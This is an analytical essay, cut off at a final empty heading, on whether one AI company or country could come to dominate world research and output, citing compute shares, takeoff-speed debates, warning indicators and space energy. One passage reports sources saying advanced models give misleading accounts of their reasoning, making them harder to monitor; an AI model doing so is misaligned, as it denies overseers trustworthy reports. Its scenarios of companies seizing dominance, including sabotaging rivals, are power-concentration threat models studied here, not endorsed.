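One company could plausibly come to do most of the world's research, although none is close to that today. Producing most of the world's output would be much harder, because before a rival caught up with its AI, the company would have to build more machines, factories and power stations than everyone else owns. In the Forethought essay, Davidson concludes that a company could outgrow the world but probably wouldn't.

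### Why research could concentrate first

The world's researchers, about ten million people, work for thousands of universities, companies and governments, and no single employer could hire most of them. If AI did most research, an organisation's research capacity would depend on how many chips it had, how good its algorithms were and how many experiments it could run. A company can buy millions of chips and keep its algorithms secret, so one company could end up with most of the world's research capacity while factories and mines still had owners all over the world.

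*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that this effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. They get the 25-fold figure by multiplying two trends: the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold.

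The chip estimate fits newer data. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold over a year and its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The estimate of a tenfold fall in costs is less certain. It is based mainly on one general-knowledge test, where the price of matching a 2022 OpenAI model fell 500-fold in under three years. Costs may fall more slowly for work as hard as research.

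MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI research effort will probably match that of all human researchers within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. They give two scenarios for the ten years after that:

| Yearly growth after AI matches human researchers | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | none | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
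| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Even in the conservative scenario, AI would do about 83% of all research after one year and 96% after two. From then on, a company's share of AI research would nearly equal its share of all research.

Discoveries increase more slowly than research effort. In the paper's main model, the conservative scenario produces more than 300 years of technological progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse also tried a version in which many experiments have to run one after another, so extra researchers soon have little to do. In that version, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises the growth of technology from 1.5% a year to only about 20%, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. A company with most of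 the world's chips but few laboratories could therefore dominate mathematics and software long before it dominated medicine or materials.

### Who has the computing power?

Among countries, research capacity is already far more concentrated than output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output but has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. China has about 10%. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports these computing estimates from Epoch AI, which relied mainly on customs records because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. China's share of the number of chips is higher, at 18%, but many of its chips are weaker. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, one of Huawei's data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus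 2 in Tennessee.

No single company has a share close to America's. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone owned about a quarter. But these companies rent many of their chips to customers or use them to choose advertisements. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains.

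For research, the computing power a company uses matters more than the computing power it owns. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which counts computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Each share is the estimate divided by the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were running worldwide, a total from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

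| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

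All five together would have had less than 40%. OpenAI also spent about half of its computing power on serving customers, which left its researchers with around 5% of the world total.

These shares could change quickly. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would have half the world's computing power in a little over five years. But its closest competitor, Anthropic, is growing faster. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing only threefold a year.

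### Chips or algorithms?

A company with a small share of the chips could still do most of the research if its algorithms were good enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years. He added that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Evidence from Anthropic supports the claim about algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer, according to remarks by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than five times the estimate for training GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Anthropic also caught up with OpenAI despite having about a third less computing power at the end of 2025.

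Kaplan's two statements are compatible because researchers need chips to find better algorithms. By a rough calculation, Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could have done 10^26 operations in two or three days. The rest of the year's computing power was available for customers and for experiments, most of which never become a product. At OpenAI, too, experiments used more computing power in 2024 than final training runs.

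It isn't clear how far algorithms could improve without more chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model in which investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute investment also slows algorithmic progress. Their model assumes that an explosion in software alone can't happen, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse give one roughly even odds.

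Gains credited to better algorithms also include gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest models used ten million times less compute than a training run of 10^26 operations, so the result may not hold for frontier models. If it does, a company's lead may depend partly on datasets, which are easier to steal than data centres.

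How much better would the algorithms have to be? If a company has 11% of the world's chips, each of its chips must do about eight times as much research as everyone else's for it to do half of all AI research. To do 90%, each must do more than 70 times as much. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Suppose research per chip improves at the same rate and the company is six months ahead of everyone else:

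| Speed of algorithmic progress | Advantage per chip | Company's share of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 2.4-fold | 23% |
| Twice today's | 6-fold | 42% |
| Five times today's | 88-fold | 92% |

METR's October assessment found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, which would put a company with such a lead in the middle row. To monopolize research, a company would therefore need either a much longer lead than any has today or a large further acceleration.

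Rivals could shorten a leader's lead by copying its capabilities. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At that rate, if a leader built something that took eight times as much compute as its rivals had, they could match it six to nine months later. But this applies to capabilities that rivals can see, and a company can use better AI for its own research than it sells. Anthropic had three unreleased models by November, and the newest scored well above its best public one.

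### Davidson's company scenario

In Davidson's scenario, one company automates AI research before anyone else and makes a burst of progress. It then secures its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips. It can outbid its rivals because its demonstrations attract more investors and its algorithms get more out of each chip. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. If it succeeds, it controls nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, counting both AI and people and adjusting for quality.

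To produce most of the world's output, the company also needs machines and buildings. Davidson puts the rest of the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company spending $1 trillion a year would need 200 years to buy half of it. So the company has to build capital that makes more capital, and get ahead of everyone else before another company matches its AI.

Davidson makes what he calls a generous assumption, that the company already has $1 trillion of physical capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If its capital doubles every month, it ends up with:

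$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

That is more than the $400 trillion everyone else has. But Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year after AGI, close to Binder's estimate. At that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need 8.6 years to reach $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing. If everyone else's capital doubled every two years, the company would need 17 years to catch up, and if it doubled every year, the company never would.

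A longer monopoly helps more than a larger starting fortune. The table shows how fast the company's capital would have to double to reach $400 trillion in time:

| Starting capital | 9-month monopoly | 2-year monopoly | 5-year monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.8 months | 2.0 months | 5.0 months |
| $1 trillion | 1.0 months | 2.8 months | 6.9 months |
| $10 trillion | 1.7 months | 4.5 months | 11.3 months |

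Yearly doubling isn't enough in any of these cases. But the $400 trillion target may be too high, because much of the world's capital would be of little use in an automated economy. If only a tenth of that capital could help make more machines, a company with $1 trillion of the right equipment would need 5.3 doublings instead of 8.6. With a nine-month monopoly, its capital would still have to double every seven weeks.

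Davidson originally said he would bet against capital doubling every month immediately after AGI. He later added a note that the period to consider begins when explosive progress in AI software slows, not when AI first matches people. By then the company's AI would be far better than human engineers and might design machines that reproduce much faster. Davidson says this makes the company's success more plausible, but the essay still calls it unlikely.

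Counting from a later date doesn't give the company more time, because a rival six months behind would still match its software about six months after progress slowed. Davidson has since said it is hard to know whether physical capital would double even every three months so soon after a software explosion.

### Kokotajlo's stronger claim

Kokotajlo is more confident that one company could outgrow the world economy. He imagines a company that sells AI products for cash and spends the money on raw materials and human labour. It uses these to build new industrial technology, which it keeps for itself, until it has a robot economy that can grow without outside help. Once that economy is larger than everyone else's, the company has little need for money.

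Davidson objected that the company's customers and suppliers would also become rich, and could use their money to buy AI and advanced machines. Kokotajlo replied that the company would keep its best technology and sell only its second-best, which would still be far better than anything else on the market. It could also refuse to sell to anyone who might use the technology to compete. This reply works only while the company has no serious rival, because customers it turned away would buy from the rival instead.

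Kokotajlo also claimed that a country as small as Israel might outgrow the world with a six-month lead. Israel produces about half a percent of world output. To exceed half of world output in six months while every other economy stood still, it would have to double its output every 24 days. Davidson's company starts with a similar share ($1 trillion of $400 trillion, or a quarter of a percent), so the two claims require nearly the same growth rate.

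Davidson asked why the gains would stay in Israel. An Israeli AI company would normally do business with some Israeli firms and many more foreign ones, so Israel would outgrow the world only if the company itself outgrew the world. Kokotajlo had assumed close cooperation between the company and the Israeli government, but he doesn't think it is necessary, since he believes the company might succeed alone.

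A friendly government would bring advantages, including land, a power grid, an army and a promise not to break the company up. But Israel would probably run short of land for factories and power stations well before it produced half of the world's output. It would then have to build abroad, on land that other governments control.

### Partners and governments

Even a company with a monopoly on frontier AI would have to bargain with ASML and other manufacturers at first, but getting computing power is a more immediate problem. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips mainly from companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Google and Meta also develop frontier AI themselves, and several of the cloud companies sell to both OpenAI and Anthropic. If one developer tried to take most of the world's chips, the owners could refuse, raise the price or keep the chips for themselves. But competitors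 do sometimes rent to each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Google already owns chips and develops AI, so it may be better placed for Davidson's scenario than a company that has to rent.

Governments are probably the biggest obstacle. Davidson notes that a company building so much industry could turn it into military power, which would give its government very strong reasons to step in. The company could lobby, fight antitrust cases and try to make the government dependent on its services. These tactics might work for nine months, since antitrust cases usually take years, but they would be much less likely to work for the 8.6 years that yearly doubling requires. A government can also act without winning a lawsuit, for example by refusing permits or taking control of the company's data centres.

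A company has one advantage over a country full of competing firms because its managers can more easily refuse deals that would spread its technology.

### What AI companies earn and spend

AI companies are growing very fast but are still tiny compared with the world economy. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. At an annual rate that is $68 billion, or about 0.05% of world output.

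Even this overstates the company's share, because GDP counts only the value a company adds to what it buys. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the quarter. If most of that was rent, Anthropic's contribution was closer to 0.02% of world output.

Growth on this scale isn't yet paying for itself. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is close to the $1 trillion in Davidson's example, but much of it will go toward using other companies' chips. Chips also can't be used to make more chips without factories.

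OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. In May, the industry's investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year. So Davidson's company would start with about as much physical capital as the entire industry now buys in a year.

Extrapolating recent revenue growth makes the company scenario look almost inevitable. World output is about $128 trillion at market exchange rates, so half is $64 trillion. The table shows when Anthropic's revenue would reach that level if it kept growing at its pace in the first, second or third quarter of 2026. The first row uses Epoch AI's revenue rate for the end of the quarter, and the others use figures from the filing.

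| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue at an annual rate | Growth in the quarter | Revenue reaches $64 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $30 billion | 233% | late 2027 |
| Second | $46 billion | 144% | mid-2028 |
| Third | $68 billion | 47% | early 2031 |

Within six months, the projected date slipped by more than three years. Epoch AI had already warned in May that the first quarter's pace was almost certainly unsustainable. Even the latest projected date is implausibly early, because it assumes growth of 47% a quarter for more than four years.

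An AI company's revenue can grow very fast at first because customers move spending to AI from other suppliers or from wages. A company that receives 0.05% of the world's spending can still gain a much larger share. As its share rises, it can keep growing quickly only if the world economy does too, or if the company makes more of the world's goods itself. Anthropic's sales figures are not evidence that it could run mines or steelworks.

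The supply of chips would slow the company down even sooner. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A company can grow faster than that as long as it can get chips from other users. Once it has most of them, keeping up fourfold growth in computing power would require the industry's investment to more than double every year, Epoch AI estimates. Five doublings from $1 trillion would bring annual investment to $32 trillion, about as much as the American economy produces in a year.

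## How much warning would there be?

If one country outgrew the world by building factories, robots and power stations, other countries would probably have several years to notice. If a lead in AI software were decisive instead, they might have only months, and most of the evidence would be inside one company.

During an AI boom, official statistics could show within months that growth is accelerating. It would take longer to tell whether one country or company is pulling ahead, because one that had merely started early would look the same at first. No statistic shows when the others can no longer reverse a lead, and people may recognise that point only after it has passed.

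### A worked example

Suppose a country with a quarter of world output suddenly starts growing 50 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world. Its share would pass 50% after 2.2 years, 75% after 4.4 years and 90% after 6.6 years, according to the gap formula.

GDP figures would show this acceleration quickly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on 29 October, four weeks after the quarter ended, put American growth at an annual rate of 3.4%. On 25 November the BEA raised the figure to 4.3%. An error of almost a percentage point could hide a modest AI boom, but it couldn't hide this one, because the leader's output would rise by 14% in a single quarter if the rest of the world grew by 3% a year.

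Responding would take longer than noticing. The table shows the leader's share of world output after some familiar delays.

| Delay | Length | Leader's share by then |
|---|---|---|
| First official GDP estimate, from the start of the quarter | 4 months | 28% |
| American law subsidising chip factories, from first bill to signature in 2022 | 2.2 years | 50% |
| European Union's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force in 2024 | 3.3 years | 63% |
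| TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona, from announcement to mass production | 4.5 years | 76% |

Governments can move faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the United States enacted a $2.2 trillion relief package 16 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. But that law mostly handed out money, and a country that wants to make its own chips or robots has to wait for factories to be built.

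It would also be hard to tell at first whether the leader would keep pulling away. If the other countries automated a year later and then grew just as fast, the leader's share would rise to 35% and stay there. During that first year, the GDP figures would be the same whether or not the others were about to automate too.

In this example, governments have just under two years between the first GDP estimate and the leader passing half of world output. With a 10-point gap, they would have more than ten years. With a 330-point gap, the leader's output would double about every 11 weeks, and the leader would pass half of world output before the first estimate came out.

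Half of world output is only a rough marker for the point of no return. Davidson argues that at that share, the leader could in principle stop trading and still pull ahead. Other countries could lose their leverage sooner, for instance if the leader learned to make its own lithography machines, or keep it longer if they could still copy the leader's technology.

### The case for years of warning

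In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for whether AI "takeoff" would be slow. Takeoff is AI's rise from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. As quoted by AI Impacts, the test counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling. Even a takeoff that is slow by this test would be extremely fast by today's standards, whereas Bostrom had used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

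Christiano reasoned that people usually build a worse version of a technology before a better one, and that a worse version of very powerful AI would still be very valuable. AI that could raise world growth to 50% a year would therefore probably arrive years before AI that could raise it to 100%.

In the discussion under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano explained the test with a simple model in which total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to the level of human output, which roughly doubles the economy. The table extends the calculation to faster growth, holding human output constant.

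| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output relative to human output when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth of the whole economy over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% |
| 5-fold | 33% | 33% |
| 10-fold | 13% | 13% |

If AI output grew tenfold a year, the economy would go from fairly ordinary growth to doubling in a year with little in between. Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, but expected several things to slow the takeoff, including that people and AI may produce more together than separately. Another commenter thought that effect was small enough to ignore.

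Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Taken at face value, this growth suggests there would be little warning, but a company can take revenue from competitors without adding much to world output.

Christiano is the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts his long argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky. But even he originally gave a 30% chance that the world would fail his test, and later raised it to 40–50%. Almost all of that probability was for cases that would only narrowly fail, and he put the chance of a really abrupt jump below 10%.

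A slow takeoff by this test could still be too fast for a leader's rivals. In the worked example, world output never doubles within a year, so the takeoff counts as slow. But when world output completes its first four-year doubling, 2.8 years into the boom, the leader already produces 58% of it.

The better reason to expect years of warning is that building things takes time, so a real country couldn't jump to a 50-point growth gap immediately. In Binder's retooling model, with half of output reinvested and a six-month construction lag, electricity and other utilities take 4.3 years to double and 6.6 years to quadruple. If a country started with a quarter of the world's output and grew as fast as utilities do in the model, while everyone else grew by 3% a year, its share would be 37% after the first doubling and 52% after the second, which would give its rivals more than six years instead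 of two.

They would also see many signs of the growth. Machinery and metals production would double within months, and companies would need land, permits, power lines and mines. A steelworks is hard to hide from satellites. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought's paper on the industrial explosion, so a doubling in one year would be obvious to anyone tracking the number.

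### The case for months of warning

The software part could be well under way before any of this construction starts. Forethought expects AI to automate cognitive work before physical work, partly because office work leaves far more records to learn from. A company can also run millions of copies of a new model as soon as it finishes training, but building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design.

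80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a scenario in which ten million AI researchers work in a data centre while daily life outside goes on as before. Less than a year later, there are 300 million AI workers, all smarter than people. A single company could then have 10 or 100 times the intellectual capacity of today's scientific community. The article contrasts this with a gradual acceleration over 5–20 years, which people with a background in economics tend to find more likely.

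GDP would barely reflect the fast version of this scenario. When a company does research for its own use, nobody buys the result, so statisticians value it at what it cost. If AI made a laboratory's research 100 times as productive for the same money, measured output wouldn't change until the company sold something. Even then GDP could understate the change, because products that become very cheap count for less.

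AI companies already have capabilities that outsiders can't test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. These sources said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

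The sources are anonymous and don't say how large the gap is. But some of the unreleased models' capabilities are publicly known. An Anthropic mathematician used one to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Both companies have stronger models than the ones they have released, so the gap between either company's internal and public models doesn't mean it is far ahead of the other. But if companies kept their best models internal, outsiders would lose their main way of measuring a lead. Current estimates that followers are several months behind come from running the same tests on publicly available models, so they could show followers catching up while the real gap grew.

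Even a company's own managers might misjudge the AI they have. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes give misleading accounts of their reasoning, which makes the models harder to monitor.

If Kokotajlo is right about how much a head start in AI matters, that head start could decide the outcome before economic output changes at all. In the LessWrong discussion of the Forethought essay, he adds that a company with better AI would become much harder to hack. With no more human leaks or spying either, rivals would struggle to find out how far behind they were.

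Power can shift before growth accelerates. By 1700, European states ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, although world economic growth had not yet noticeably sped up. But they did this largely by force. A country that wanted to outgrow the world peacefully would have to turn its lead in AI into factories, which other countries could see. If building them took years, rivals would have warning, but they would have to respond to a country whose AI was already well ahead of theirs.

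### What an observer could track

No single indicator would be conclusive. The most useful ones can show preparations for a boom after advances in the AI laboratory but before the growth appears in GDP reports.

| Indicator | What a sharp change would suggest | Delay | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Companies are preparing for much faster growth | 1–3 months after the quarter | US business investment up at a 12.7% annual rate; information processing equipment up 37.4% |
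| Machinery and electricity output | Retooling has begun | Weeks to months | Machinery is 1.1% of US output, against 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy |
| Robot production | Machines are replacing manual workers | A few months | Over 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Real interest rates | Investors expect faster growth | None | 2.92% on ten-year US government bonds on 16 November |
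| Concentration of compute | One actor could come to do most research | Months | The US acquired 78% of the computing power added in early 2026; the largest developer used 11% of the world total at the end of 2025 |
| Gap between internal and public models | A company has a hidden lead | Until someone discloses it | "Far more powerful", with no figure |
| New limits on technology sales | The leader is trying to stop copying | None for laws; companies may never announce theirs | China's draft controls on 23 AI technologies |

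American investment is far too low to match Binder's transition. Private investment is about 18% of GDP, while a country holding its consumption at today's level would be reinvesting more than 60% of its output by the second year of the transition. The mix of investment does look a little like the start of the transition, since *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) reports that spending on equipment surged that quarter while investment in housing fell at an annual rate of 3.3%. But high mortgage rates explain the fall in housing.

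Investment can also mislead observers about where growth is happening. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes that much of the AI spending in the third quarter still went on imports. According to Brown, the later upward revision to GDP reflected stronger consumer spending as well as stronger investment in AI and software.

Which country appears to be ahead depends on the indicator. Computing power is concentrated in the United States, while Chinese companies make nearly all humanoid robots, so an observer who tracked only one of these could focus on the wrong country.

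### Do interest rates already show a boom coming?

Real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) could in theory give the earliest public warning. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) argues that people have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in ten years or expect AI to kill them, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract their money. High real rates could therefore reflect either expectation.

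When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or financial markets were badly wrong.

Rates have risen a lot since then. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) showed that most of the rise in ten-year American yields since February came from the real rate, not expected inflation. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% ten days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

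AI may be pushing interest rates up simply because AI companies are borrowing so much. Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, double the total for all of 2025. Analysts in the article also cited government deficits, solid growth and expected rate rises by central banks as reasons for higher yields.

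Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits for high long-term yields. AI shares fell sharply in early November on worries about tighter rules for data centres, but long-term yields hardly moved. If AI had been holding yields up, yields should have fallen too. That is a reasonable test, though one week of trading is not much evidence.

Yields would be hard to interpret even without these other causes. In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate rises by one percentage point for each extra point of expected consumption growth. If investors were certain that growth would be 50 points higher in the last two of the next ten years, the ten-year real yield would be about 10 points higher. If they gave such a boom a one-in-ten chance, the yield would be only about 0.65 points higher, and it moved by almost half that much in ten days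 in November. Current yields therefore suggest that investors aren't confident of an explosive boom within a decade, but they may still take the possibility seriously.

Interest rates are also a poor guide to which country will lead, because investors can lend across borders. In August, British and German real yields were at their highest in more than a decade too.

### Limits on sales

New restrictions on selling technology would be the clearest sign that a leading country was trying to stay ahead. A country that only wanted to get richer would sell its AI and robots abroad. A fast-growing country that turns down profitable exports is therefore more worrying than one that grows slightly faster and sells to everyone.

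Motives could be hard to judge here too. Mills describes a proposal under which the top companies would keep their most advanced models to themselves and give outsiders access only through products for business, science and mathematics. Companies might do this purely for safety, but it closely resembles Kokotajlo's scenario, in which a company keeps its best technology and sells the second-best.

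Outside evaluators could help tell the difference. Access to a company's internal data, like METR's at Anthropic, could give months more warning than GDP figures, but the company decides how much of the evidence to make public.

### Why warning might not lead to action

A country can outgrow the others without breaking any rule, because no treaty limits its share of world output. Governments also have no standard response to another country growing too fast. If they imposed embargoes or seized the leading country's factories, they might break trade agreements and look like the aggressors.

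Many other countries would also benefit from the boom. German manufacturers would run their plants with American AI, mining countries would sell more copper, and foreign investors would own shares in the leader's companies. A country growing by 6% a year would be having its best decade in generations, even as its share of the world economy collapsed. Few of its voters would want to end the boom because another country was growing by 56%.

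Suppliers would find it hard to act together. If one of five companies that make a robot part refuses to sell to the leader, it loses the business and the other four fill the order, so each would want the others to do the refusing. A sole supplier such as ASML has more power, but its government would have to accept ASML losing its best customer.

Governments would probably disagree about what was happening, too. Economists can't agree on why bond yields have risen this year, even though anyone can look the yields up. A sudden growth gap would be at least as easy to explain away. Some rivals would blame government borrowing or a stock market bubble, and others would expect their own boom a year later. As long as these views were plausible, waiting would seem sensible to them.

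Other countries lose leverage over the leader while they wait for better evidence. A year into the worked example, they still produce 65% of world output, and the leader may still depend on their chip-making machines and minerals. After three years they produce 40%, and the leader has had time to build replacements.

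## Would a dominant share last, and what would it give its holder?

A lead built on better technology would probably fade once technology stopped improving, unless the leader had used that lead to gain control of more land, energy and minerals. By far the largest unclaimed supply of energy is in space, and Davidson thinks a country that took that energy while ahead could stay ahead permanently. The power this would bring depends on how much of the country's output its government could direct.

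### When technology reaches its limits

Better technology gets more out of the same land, energy and minerals, but physics limits how much more. In the Forethought essay's hypothetical example, the United States produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Eventually the United States reaches the limit and stops growing, while other countries keep improving their technology until they reach it too. From then on, a country's output depends mostly on the resources it holds.

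Suppose the leader produces 90 units a year and everyone else produces 10, but the leader holds only a tenth of Earth's usable resources. (The United States has about 6% of the world's land.) Once the others can use their resources as well as the leader does, they can produce nine times as much, or 810 units. The leader still makes 90 units, but its share has fallen from 90% to 10%.

The table shows how long this would take for leaders with different shares of Earth's resources. In every case the leader starts at 90% of output and has stopped growing.

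| Leader's share of resources, and its final share of output | Growth needed elsewhere | Years if others double yearly | Years if others grow 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 171-fold | 7.4 | 174 |
| 10% | 81-fold | 6.3 | 149 |
| 25% | 27-fold | 4.8 | 112 |
| 50% | 9-fold | 3.2 | 74 |

If the rest of the world's output grew 3% a year, a temporary lead could outlast everyone alive when it began, but if that output could double every year, the leader would lose its majority in a little over three years.

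The leader could try to buy more resources before the others caught up. With 90% of the world's income, it could outbid anyone for foreign farmland and mines, although foreign governments could refuse the sales or tax the owners later. In the LessWrong discussion of the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo accepts that a leader would eventually have to conquer territory or expand into space, because otherwise the rest of the world would catch up. A leader that turned to conquest would no longer be outgrowing the world peacefully.

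It isn't clear how soon the limits would matter. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and Earth absorbs about 6,000 times that much sunlight. Waste heat could become a problem long before the economy used that much power. A world economy 75 times its present size, large enough for the leader to produce 99% of output, would need about 1,500 terawatts at today's energy use per unit of output. If nuclear plants supplied that power, their heat alone would warm the planet roughly three quarters as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A more energy-efficient economy could grow further before producing that much heat, and solar power would add much less heat.

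### Energy from space

Davidson's second argument is that a country could outgrow the world by taking resources that nobody controls yet. He mentions the high seas and patents, but sunlight in space matters far more. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so collecting all the energy the Sun emits could raise economic output about a billionfold if raw materials didn't run out first. Whoever controlled that energy would hardly need Earth's resources.

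The effect on countries' shares of world output would depend on how they divided the new resources from space. Dividing them in proportion to output can make a lead permanent without making it larger. A country with 60% of output would get 60% of the new resources and be no more dominant than before. But a country with 90% of output and a tenth of Earth's resources would then hold 90% of nearly all resources, so its share of output would no longer fall back to 10% when the others caught up technologically.

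In a winner-takes-all race, the country with 60% of output might get more than 90% of the energy. Davidson leaves open whether this outcome is more likely than the alternatives. Other countries would have strong reasons to resist if they expected the leader to take everything. The leader might overcome their resistance by making a believable promise to respect their sovereignty on Earth, or by moving too quickly for them to respond.

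A proportional split also seems unlikely to happen by itself, because getting to space first depends on rockets and factories rather than GDP. The Bennett School's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) describes how one American company, SpaceX, dominates the launch market. It argues that rivalry between governments delays regulation because each wants to support its own national champion.

### Would the first mover take everything?

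An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, argues in detail that a dominant share could last. It considers a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. Machines would mine asteroids and turn the material into panels, which would power more mining. The essay estimates that construction could begin between 2035 and 2060 and take between 20 and 60 years, a range its author calls a subjective opinion.

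Most of the growth would come at the end. In a 2013 plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, machines mine 99% of the material in the last four years of a 31-year period. A small head start could therefore become a large lead. The essay estimates that a swarm's panel area would be 80 times its starting size after four years and 150 times after five. If the first country spent $500 million on the initial panels, a rival starting four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

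That is less of an obstacle than it sounds, since the AI industry already invests far more than $40 billion a year. The essay adds that building and launching so many panels might take too long, which is a better reason to think the rival couldn't catch up. Suppose the rival didn't try to catch up and followed the same path four years behind. If both swarms kept growing 1.9-fold a year, as the leader's does in its fifth year, the leader's would be about 13 times as large. When they ran out of room, the leader would have about 93% of the energy, even if the two countries had started with equal economies.

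For this to happen, the rival would have to wait four years. One commenter argued that no country with the technology would wait even one, because everyone would know how damaging a delay would be. The essay suggests that a first mover could pass its swarm off as an asteroid-mining business, since thin panels facing the right way would be almost invisible from Earth. But its author gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could hide a swarm this way, and even then not for long.

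A late starter might still be able to take sunlight from the first mover by putting its panels closer to the Sun, where they would shade the ones behind them. Heat would limit how close the panels could go. The essay gives this shading as a reason to doubt that several countries could share the Sun's energy stably. It could equally stop the first mover from keeping its share, unless the first mover was willing to destroy the late starter's panels.

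Davidson thinks other rich countries could also buy their way into space, but Kokotajlo expects whoever builds the spacecraft to decide who gets what, however much money others have. A leader with a close rival would find it much harder to keep other countries out.

### Cost and feasibility

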